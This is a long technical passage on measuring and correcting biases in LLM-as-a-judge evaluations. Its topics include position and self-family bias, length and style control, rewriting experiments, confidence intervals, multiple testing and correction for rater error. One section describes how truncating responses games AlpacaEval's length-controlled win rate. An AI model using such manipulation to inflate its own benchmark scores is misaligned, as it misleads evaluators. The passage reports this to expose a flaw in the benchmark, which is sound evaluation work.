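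Familiarity probably explains part of a rater's preference for responses from its own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and responses from the rater's own family were on average about twice as probable per token. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a response both more predictable and more appealing. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the models' names won't remove the preference, because the text itself will still be familiar.

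These are older, relatively small models, and the size of the effect depends on which raters are included. Without Qwen as a rater, the average falls from 6.7 points to 3.7. Still, a few points can change the order of two models with similar win rates. In studies of traits, any habit typical of the rater's own family may seem to help responses win.

### Swapping the order of the responses

The same experiment shows how badly position bias can affect a rater. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of two responses, the raters changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs. The figure was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

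Random error alone can't explain the highest of these rates. If a rater picks the response it prefers independently each time with probability *p*, its two choices will conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. If a rater ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability *q*, its choices will conflict with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which ranges from 50% to 100%. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to picking the first response about 88% of the time.

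Recent models do much better. *Reliability without Validity* found that on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 3.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3.8%. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, changed its verdict in 18.9%. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, Qwen's rate rose to 36.7%, while the rates for Gemini and Claude fell to about 2%.

Repeating the same request doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent rater when it judged the same pair again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time. Testing a rater on two identical responses can miss the bias too. *Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash on identical responses, but *Reliability without Validity* found that it favored one position by 12.5 percentage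 points on MT-Bench pairs. A rater can easily call identical responses a tie, but it usually has to choose when they differ.

The standard remedy for position bias is to show the rater each pair of responses in both orders and count conflicting choices as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. A rater that always picked the first response would then produce only ties, so its bias couldn't favor either model.

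Swapping also turns some correct verdicts into ties. *Judging the Judges* tested this on 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Swapping lowered the accuracy of all five raters, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. On MT-Bench, where people called many pairs a tie, swapping slightly raised every rater's agreement with people.

Swapping the order of the responses can also hide other biases. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a pair counts as evenly split if the raters' choice reverses when the order is swapped. More than half of the pairs reversed, so they couldn't add to the estimate of family preference even if the raters had one. The average preference was 6.7 points across all pairs, but 21.1 among pairs where the raters chose the same response both times. The researchers don't treat 21.1 as the true value, because Qwen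 contributed many more consistent pairs than Gemma did.

Swapping the order of the responses doesn't change how the rater weighs traits such as length. A rater that favors long responses will favor them in either order. If the rater prefers A, swapping can't show whether A is longer and the rater favors length, or A is shorter and the rater penalizes length.

### Giving each rater its own parameters

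Another remedy is to use several raters and allow for differences between them. The method from Xu and colleagues gives each rater a number, $\gamma_k$. If two language models' scores differ by 1, a rater with $\gamma_k = 2$ prefers the better model 88% of the time, and one with $\gamma_k = 0.2$ prefers it 55% of the time. The second rater's verdicts are nearly random, so they have little influence on the estimated scores. The method estimates each $\gamma_k$ from the verdicts, without human labels.

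A model with rater parameters improves on the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all raters alike. In simulations where raters differed in sensitivity, the standard model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time. More data made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. With rater parameters, the intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. On real benchmarks, the model's rankings also matched human preferences better than unweighted rankings did.

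But $\gamma_k$ measures how closely a rater follows the ranking estimated from all the raters, which Xu and colleagues note is not a measure of objective correctness. Suppose that eight of ten raters reward padding and the other two ignore it. The estimated ranking will partly reflect length, so the two raters with better judgment may get low values of $\gamma_k$, and the method would then reduce their influence.

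A single number per rater also can't describe different tastes. If one rater values accuracy most and another values warmth, no pair of values for $\gamma_k$ can produce both sets of verdicts from a single ranking of models. A family preference doesn't fit either, since it depends on which rater is judging which model. An evaluator could add a parameter for that, much as Awuni and colleagues do with $h_{jc}$, but the result would still describe which raters favor which models, not traits.

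Cao and colleagues' formula gives every rater a separate weight for each trait. They can estimate those weights only because the trait judgments come from separate questions. They also replaced the raters' weights, keeping each rater's trait judgments and fitting new weights to the labels in each data set. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 raters improved. The new weights change which response wins but not which one the rater judges more verbose.

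## Separating one trait from the others that come with it

Ordinary response pairs make it hard to estimate how much weight a rater gives to length, because longer responses also tend to have more headings, more examples and more correct content. A rater that usually picks the longer response may favor length itself or something that comes with it. This problem, called confounding, can also distort a description of the models, because one habit can look like several separate ones.

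### A worked example

Suppose a rater compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts, with these results:

| | Pairs | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's response is longer | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

A's overall win rate of 56% suggests that it is slightly better. But each model wins 60% of the pairs in which its own response is longer, so A leads only because it is longer more often. To estimate what would happen at equal length, let *s* be 1 if A's response is longer and −1 if B's is, and fit

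$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w s),$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The two win rates require $b + w = \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ and $b - w = -0.405$, so *b* is 0 and *w* is 0.405. At equal length *s* is 0, and the predicted win rate is 50%.

The coefficient *w* describes the rater, because it measures how length affects the rater's verdicts. The difference in length between the responses measures the trait itself. A's response is longer in 800 pairs and B's in 200, a net share of 0.60. A rater that preferred shorter responses equally strongly would pick A in 40% of the 800 pairs and 60% of the 200. A's win rate would then be 44% and *w* would be −0.405, but the net share would still be 0.60.

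The estimate of 50% also depends on the 200 pairs in which B is longer. If A were longer in all 1,000 pairs and won 60% of them, the data would determine only the sum of *b* and *w*. That result could mean that A is better and length doesn't affect the rater's choices, or that A is no better and the rater favors length.

Correlated traits can make one difference between models look like two. Suppose model A writes the longer response in 800 of 1,000 pairs. Suppose also that the longer response has more headings in 75% of pairs, whichever model wrote it, and the shorter one has more in the other 25%. A then has more headings in 600 of the 800 pairs where it is longer and 50 of the 200 where it is shorter, for a net share of (650 − 350) / 1,000 = 0.30. A does use more headings, and readers would notice. But the two models would use them equally often in responses of equal length, so an analyst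 who reports "longer" and "more headings" as separate findings has probably counted one habit twice.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a rater, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's responses with a baseline's, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Models could raise their win rates considerably just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each win rate would be if the two responses had the same length. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, they fit

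$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The θ terms represent the models' general strength. Δ is the length of the model's response minus the baseline's, and dividing by its standard deviation puts it on a common scale. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. The last term allows for instructions that the baseline handles unusually well or badly. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

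The coefficient $\phi_m$ shows how the rater's choices varied with length when it judged model *m*, not whether *m* is wordy, which depends on Δ.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
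| | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Ordinary | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and much of it for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed instructions than with the concise ones. The correction may be incomplete, or Claude's detailed responses may have been better.

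On the March 2024 leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. Its responses averaged a little over half the length of the baseline's. A wordier open model, Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, dropped eight places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

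A model's developer can also exploit a length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all the losing responses were then very short, so the regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

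A simpler method is to calculate the win rate separately for pairs where the model's response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then average the two rates. In the worked example, this also gives (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%. But the average becomes unstable when one group is small, and the truncation trick raised the averaged win rate by 40.8 points.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors. LMSYS, the group behind the site at the time, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of each response in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold elements. The probability that A beats B becomes

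$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}\right),$$

where $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature *k* in A's response. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, but one of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. The normalization puts all four features on one scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

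The β scores rank the models with style held constant, and the γ coefficients describe the voters. LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the predicted win rate from 50% to σ(0.249), or about 56%. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

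Arena, as the site is now called, still uses this technique. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the new search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. Arena still publishes a style-controlled table for text. In the forum post *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that this table lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had joined the text leaderboard in May 2026, and a maintainer added it by hand.

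The same month, Arena extended the method to two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some chats with a single model into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these chats favored the response on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

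### How correlated traits change the coefficients

The coefficient for lists in LMSYS's table falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Responses with more lists are usually longer, so without a length term the list coefficient absorbs part of the effect of length. In a linear regression the relationship is exact:

$$\gamma_{\text{lists, without length}} = \gamma_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_{\text{length}} \times \delta,$$

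where δ is how much longer a response tends to be for each extra unit of lists, with the other features held constant. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, but LMSYS's figures imply that δ is about (0.111 − 0.031) / 0.249 = 0.32.

The larger of the two list coefficients predicts how much more often a response with more lists wins, including any effect of the extra length that usually comes with them. The smaller predicts the same thing for responses of equal length. Anyone who reports that voters "like lists" should therefore say which other features the regression included.

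Strong correlations also make coefficients less precise. If two features have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each coefficient increases by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, called the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so the standard error more than doubles. If the longer response always had proportionally more headings, no regression could separate the effects of length and headings, because many different pairs of coefficients would give the same predictions.

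*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the Arena regression. A program can count emojis, but the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort each response into one of five tones from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042, but fell to 0.029 when the regression included length and formatting, so part of the apparent benefit of a very positive tone came from other aspects of style. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and the coefficient for emojis was close to zero. Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

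The prompt can also be a confounder. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me". Voters who make that request want an insult, so the result doesn't show that people generally prefer hostile answers.

### When length carries useful content

The main objection to controlling for length is that it can remove credit for real merit. Suppose the rater in the worked example judges only the amount of correct content, and the longer response always contains more. The table of results and the estimate of 50% at equal length would be the same. But A would have given more correct content on 800 of the 1,000 prompts, and the adjustment would hide that.

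Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length raises win rates mainly by adding information. They used GPT-4 as both the rater and the baseline, and measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Repeating each GPT-4 response so that it appeared three times in a row added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. Asking for thorough answers raised the win rate, and asking for brief ones lowered it.

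This shows that a rater doesn't reward every kind of extra text, but length could still have an effect of its own. Repeating a response three times is an obvious defect, which could outweigh any preference for length. The padded pairs in *Judging the Judges* are a better test because the extra words added no facts. Only Llama and the Gemini models rewarded the padding, so the objection is stronger for some raters than for others.

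Another reply is that AlpacaEval's length-adjusted ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's more closely than the original did. Chatbot Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, so it reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. If AlpacaEval's rater had favored length only as much as people did, removing the effect of length should have made the two rankings less similar. The closer agreement therefore suggests that the rater favored length too much, though it doesn't show that the whole effect should be removed.

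Hu and colleagues suggest comparing each response with a baseline response of similar length. They tested this on Tülu 2 models before and after training on preference data, which tends to make responses longer. Training raised win rates with or without length matching, but the gain was smaller with it. Matching lengths avoids extrapolating from pairs of unequal length, but it still doesn't reward a model for giving a longer answer when one is needed.

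*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that many prompts have no obvious right length for a response, and proposes stating a length limit in the prompt. It also found that length-controlled win rates can still be manipulated. Changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

Whether to adjust the win rate for length depends on the question. The ordinary win rate measures how often the rater prefers A's responses as they are. The adjusted one estimates how often it would prefer them if they were no longer than B's. LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment can't fully separate style from substance, since a step-by-step explanation may make a response both longer and better.

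### Citations in preference data

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) carefully separates correlated features using 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from SciArena, where researchers had voted for the better answer. Four raters judged the same pairs.

The regression included the number of citations in a response and the diversity of its sources, measured as entropy. Eight citations to eight different papers have a diversity of 3 bits, while eight citations split evenly between two papers have a diversity of 1 bit. The regression also included the age of the sources, the length of the response and how much of its content was missing from the other response. All the variance inflation factors were below 2, so correlation between the features increased the standard errors by at most about 41%.

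The comparisons involved 23 models, which creates another possible confounder. If a strong model also happened to cite varied sources, an ordinary regression could credit its wins to the citations. Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model,

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = X\beta + Zu,$$

where *P* is the probability that the first response wins. The fixed effects β apply to every pair, and the random effects *u* vary by group. Some of the random effects represent the strength of each model, and others let the effect of a feature such as length differ between subjects, question types or pairs of models.

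A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation diversity raised a response's chance of winning a human vote by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase for the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. People seem to prefer varied sources but fewer citations. An analyst who included only the number of citations might miss this, because responses with more citations often have more varied sources, so the two effects partly cancel.

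All four raters rewarded diversity more than people did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge responses, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B penalized them by 2.1. The effects for Gemma and Qwen were not statistically significant.

The coefficients also depend on the data. Length was not significantly correlated with human votes in SciArena, but in ResearchQA, a second set with 169 pairs and different human judges, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning a human vote. Hou and colleagues stress that these results are correlations and don't show that citations cause people or raters to prefer a response.

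To learn more about causes, they edited the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the answers unchanged. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or scrambling the words in the titles, reduced the raters' preference for a response by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong past years reduced it more than impossible future years, so it isn't clear that the raters were checking whether the citations were valid. But the edits certainly affected the raters' verdicts, because nothing else had changed.

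### Rewriting responses to change one trait

Traits such as tone are harder to edit than a list of references. A language model can rewrite a response to make it more positive, but it may also fix the spelling, and a rater might reward the better spelling instead of the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting every response twice. It studies reward models, which give a single response a score that stands in for human preference.

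Suppose the original response *y* has the trait. The first rewrite, *y*′, removes it, and the second, *y*″, puts it back. The estimated effect of the trait on the score *R* is

$$R(y'') - R(y') \quad \text{instead of} \quad R(y) - R(y').$$

The rewriter produced both *y*′ and *y*″, so they should share its side effects. If the original response lacks the trait, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

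Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer, by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should affect a review's score, but the first letter should not. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole data set, the double rewrite also gave an effect near zero, however many typos they added. The other estimates got worse as the typos increased.

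Regression can hold constant only the features someone has thought to measure. In this test, an analyst who didn't know about the typos would have blamed the vowels, and more data would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. Rewriting a response preserves whatever content the rewriter leaves alone, even if nobody has listed it, so a difference in score is evidence that the edit caused it. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested.

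*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test automatic raters as well as reward models. It changed length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 prompts for each, and three people judged every pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A preference for a trait is not necessarily a mistake, because people may share it. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

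The method works only if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change. Fixing typos usually meets this condition, but lengthening a response may not. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also mentions jogging, a duration of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol. If lengthening adds facts and shortening removes them, a second rewrite won't cancel the difference, and the experiment measures length and information together.

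Later studies have checked their rewrites separately. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six graduate students compare 250 wordier answers with the originals to see whether the extra words had changed the quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models score rewrites on whether they changed the intended feature and nothing else. But even a perfect rewrite would show only how a rater responds to a trait, not which model displays it more.

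## Sampling error, repeated testing and rater error

Suppose an evaluator tests only one trait, and a rater finds model A more concise than model B in 55% of 500 pairs of responses. The models could still be equally concise, because another 500 prompts might have given a different figure and the rater might have misjudged some of the pairs. Adding pairs reduces the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but it doesn't remove any bias the rater has toward A.

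### Confidence intervals

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one such sample to another. For a share *p* of *n* independent pairs without ties, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} = 0.022.$$

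A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 50.6% to 59.4%. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. This interval excludes 50%, so chance alone would rarely produce the result. But the true share might be only 51%, a difference few readers would notice.

With ties, the standard error of the net share *s* is

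$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d - s^2}{n}},$$

where *d* is the share of pairs that aren't ties. The two splits of 500 pairs that both gave a net share of 0.40 therefore have different intervals. With 300 pairs for A, 100 for B and 100 ties, the interval is 0.33 to 0.47. With 200 for A and 300 ties, it is 0.36 to 0.44, because the results vary less from pair to pair.

An evaluator can also calculate in advance how many pairs a test needs. Miller's formula gives about 780 pairs without ties for an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 55%. With 500 pairs, the chance falls to about 61%. Detecting a net share of 0.05, the smallest that VibeCheck keeps, takes about 3,100 pairs.

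### Testing many traits at once

A 95% interval excludes the true value 5% of the time. If an evaluator tests 40 traits on two models that don't differ on any of them, the models will appear to differ on about two. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 40 traits, each test gets an error rate of 0.05/40, or 0.125%, and the interval extends 3.23 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The result of 55% in 500 pairs then has an interval of 47.8% to 62.2%, which includes 50%. An evaluator who tested 40 traits and then picked out conciseness therefore could not report a difference, even though the same result would be sufficient if conciseness were the only trait tested.

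Correcting for repeated testing raises the required share by only a few percentage points. With 500 pairs, an observed share must reach about 54.4% to exclude 50% in a single test. The threshold rises to 57.2% for 40 tests and 58.3% for 240 tests, enough for 40 traits in each of six models. Most of the large differences that Findeis and colleagues found between GPT-4o and other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's verbosity score of 0.70, easily pass the corrected test. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.07 could be due to chance even without a correction.

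The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when traits overlap, because tests for traits such as "more verbose" and "more thorough" will often succeed or fail together. The correction also applies to rankings. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) ranked models by their Bonferroni-corrected intervals and treated models with overlapping intervals as tied.

### Reusing the same prompts

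The formulas above assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 500 pairs come from 100 prompts, with five responses from each model to each prompt. If a prompt asks for a one-line definition, A may be more concise all five times for the same reason. The five pairs then contain less information than five pairs from different prompts.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has *m* pairs and any two results within it have a correlation of *r*, the standard error increases by a factor of

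$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for 55% widens by a factor of 1.73, to between 47.4% and 62.6%. If all five results for each prompt always match, the evaluator effectively has 100 independent observations, and the interval is 45.2% to 64.8%.

Miller shows how to calculate a clustered standard error from the data by including the covariance between results in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies this much between tests, the evaluator has to measure it each time.

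Repeated responses still help, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers to a given prompt. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions are right-or-wrong and their difficulty is evenly spread, sampling two answers per question reduces the variance by a third. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator who can collect more pairs should therefore usually add prompts rather than more responses to the same prompts. Repeated ratings of one pair help even less, and averaging them into a single score keeps them from counting as separate evidence.

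*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that makes these calculations easy. It handles paired comparisons, clustered data and multiple tests, using statistical methods that are decades old.

### Separate pairs for discovery and testing

Correcting for the number of tests works when the evaluator chose the traits before looking at the responses, but not when a language model read the responses first and proposed traits that seem to distinguish them. Even if the model lists only ten traits, it effectively searched through far more and kept those that happened to fit.

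Suppose a rater model compares models A and B on 40 traits, using 100 pairs of responses, and the two models don't really differ in any of the traits. For each trait, the share of pairs in which A is rated higher has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the results for different traits are independent, the trait that favors A most will show A ahead in about 61% of pairs on average. On new pairs, the expected share for that trait is 50%.

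The remedy is to propose traits using some of the pairs and test them on held-out pairs. The evaluator then has to correct only for the traits tested on the held-out pairs. With ten traits and 500 held-out pairs, the required share is 56.3%, even if the evaluator considered thousands of traits before choosing those ten.

Holding out pairs for testing reduces precision only slightly. An evaluator with 1,000 pairs who uses 200 for discovery has 800 left, which widens the interval around 50% from ±3.1 points to ±3.5. The split should be by prompt, because if responses to the same prompt are in both sets, a quirk of that prompt can suggest a trait during discovery and then make it pass the test. The held-out pairs also provide a valid test only once, because an evaluator who rewords a failed trait until it passes is using them as discovery data.

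### The mix of prompts

Even a precise result applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample. Suppose A gives the longer response in 70% of coding pairs and 40% of writing pairs. The overall figure depends on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator used:

| Coding prompts | Writing prompts | Pairs in which A is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% |

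A is wordier overall whenever more than a third of the prompts are about coding. Two evaluators with different mixes of prompts could therefore disagree about which model is wordier, and both would be right about their own prompts. More pairs with the same mix would only make each evaluator more confident.

If the evaluator reports the two categories separately, readers can calculate the figure for their own mix. But the estimate will be imprecise if the sample had few prompts of the kind they care about. For a reader who mostly writes, the reweighted figure is 46% ± 7.7 points with 400 coding pairs and 100 writing pairs, and 46% ± 4.2 points with 100 coding pairs and 400 writing pairs.

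### The reference model and non-transitive results

Evaluators often compare every model with a single reference model to save money. This assumes that if A beats the reference by more than B does, A would also beat B. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on 20 models with prompts from AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as the rater, they used each model in turn as the reference, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20. On average, two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

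Some of these changes could be due to chance, since closely matched models can easily swap places. But verdicts on individual prompts were also inconsistent. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker rater, did so on 21% to 23% of prompts. Both raters are old, and newer ones may well do so less often.

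Averaging over prompts removed the cycles but left smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, when both rankings controlled for length.

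Trait comparisons can be non-transitive even without any rater error. Suppose three models write responses of these lengths, in words:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

A's response is longer than B's on two of the three prompts, B's is longer than C's on two, and C's is longer than A's on two. No ranking by length can match all three results, even though each model averages 200 words per response. This can happen because the net share ignores how much longer a response is, which is another reason to compare A and B directly if the claim is about them.

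### When the rater makes mistakes

All of these calculations treat the rater's answers as correct. Suppose that one response in every pair really is more formal, and that the rater identifies it 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. If A's true share is θ, the rater will report

$$p = 0.8\theta + 0.2(1-\theta) = 0.2 + 0.6\theta.$$

An observed share of 62% therefore implies a true share of (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6, or 70%. These errors make differences look smaller than they are, but can't reverse their direction. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is more formal will need more pairs, but can otherwise ignore the errors.

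The general formula uses two accuracy rates. Let $q_A$ be how often the rater is right when A's response shows more of the trait, and $q_B$ how often it is right when B's does. Then

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to automatic raters, using a small calibration set labeled by people to estimate the two rates. On Chatbot Arena data for six models, the correction brought the average error in the win rates close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time.

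The correction makes the result less precise because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the sampling error. With 500 rated pairs and known accuracy rates, the corrected 70% has an interval of about ±7 points. If the evaluator estimates the rates from 200 human-labeled pairs, 100 of each kind, the interval widens to about ±12 points. Having people label 200 random pairs, without using the rater, would give an interval of ±6.4 points.

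Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rater does better than the human labels alone. If the rater is equally accurate in both directions and can judge an unlimited number of pairs, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. At 85% accuracy it helps only when the true share is near 50%, and the range of shares where it helps widens as accuracy improves. None of the seven raters they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judgments are easier.

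### Errors that favor one model

A rater's mistakes can also favor one side, for instance because it likes its own family's style. Suppose A and B are equally formal overall, so each has the more formal response in 50% of pairs. The rater wrongly picks A in 30% of the pairs where B is more formal, and wrongly picks B in 10% of the pairs where A is. It reports

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

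The rater is still right 80% of the time. An evaluator who knows only this figure and applies the simple correction gets (0.60 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%. The general formula, with $q_A = 0.9$ and $q_B = 0.7$, gives 50%.

A rater's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to its bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a rater that agrees with the true labels in a share *r* of cases can misestimate the average by as much as 1 − *r*. At 85% agreement, the reported share could be wrong by up to 15 percentage points, far more than the difference between many models.

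A rater's accuracy rates, measured on one set of models, may also be wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to multiple-choice biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could check every estimate. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the rater's marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same rater accuracy rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded zero.

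The rater was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The denominator in the correction, $q_A + q_B - 1$, is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. In Fiedler's version, which concerns right and wrong answers, it was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided the false certainty, but the resulting interval, −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful.

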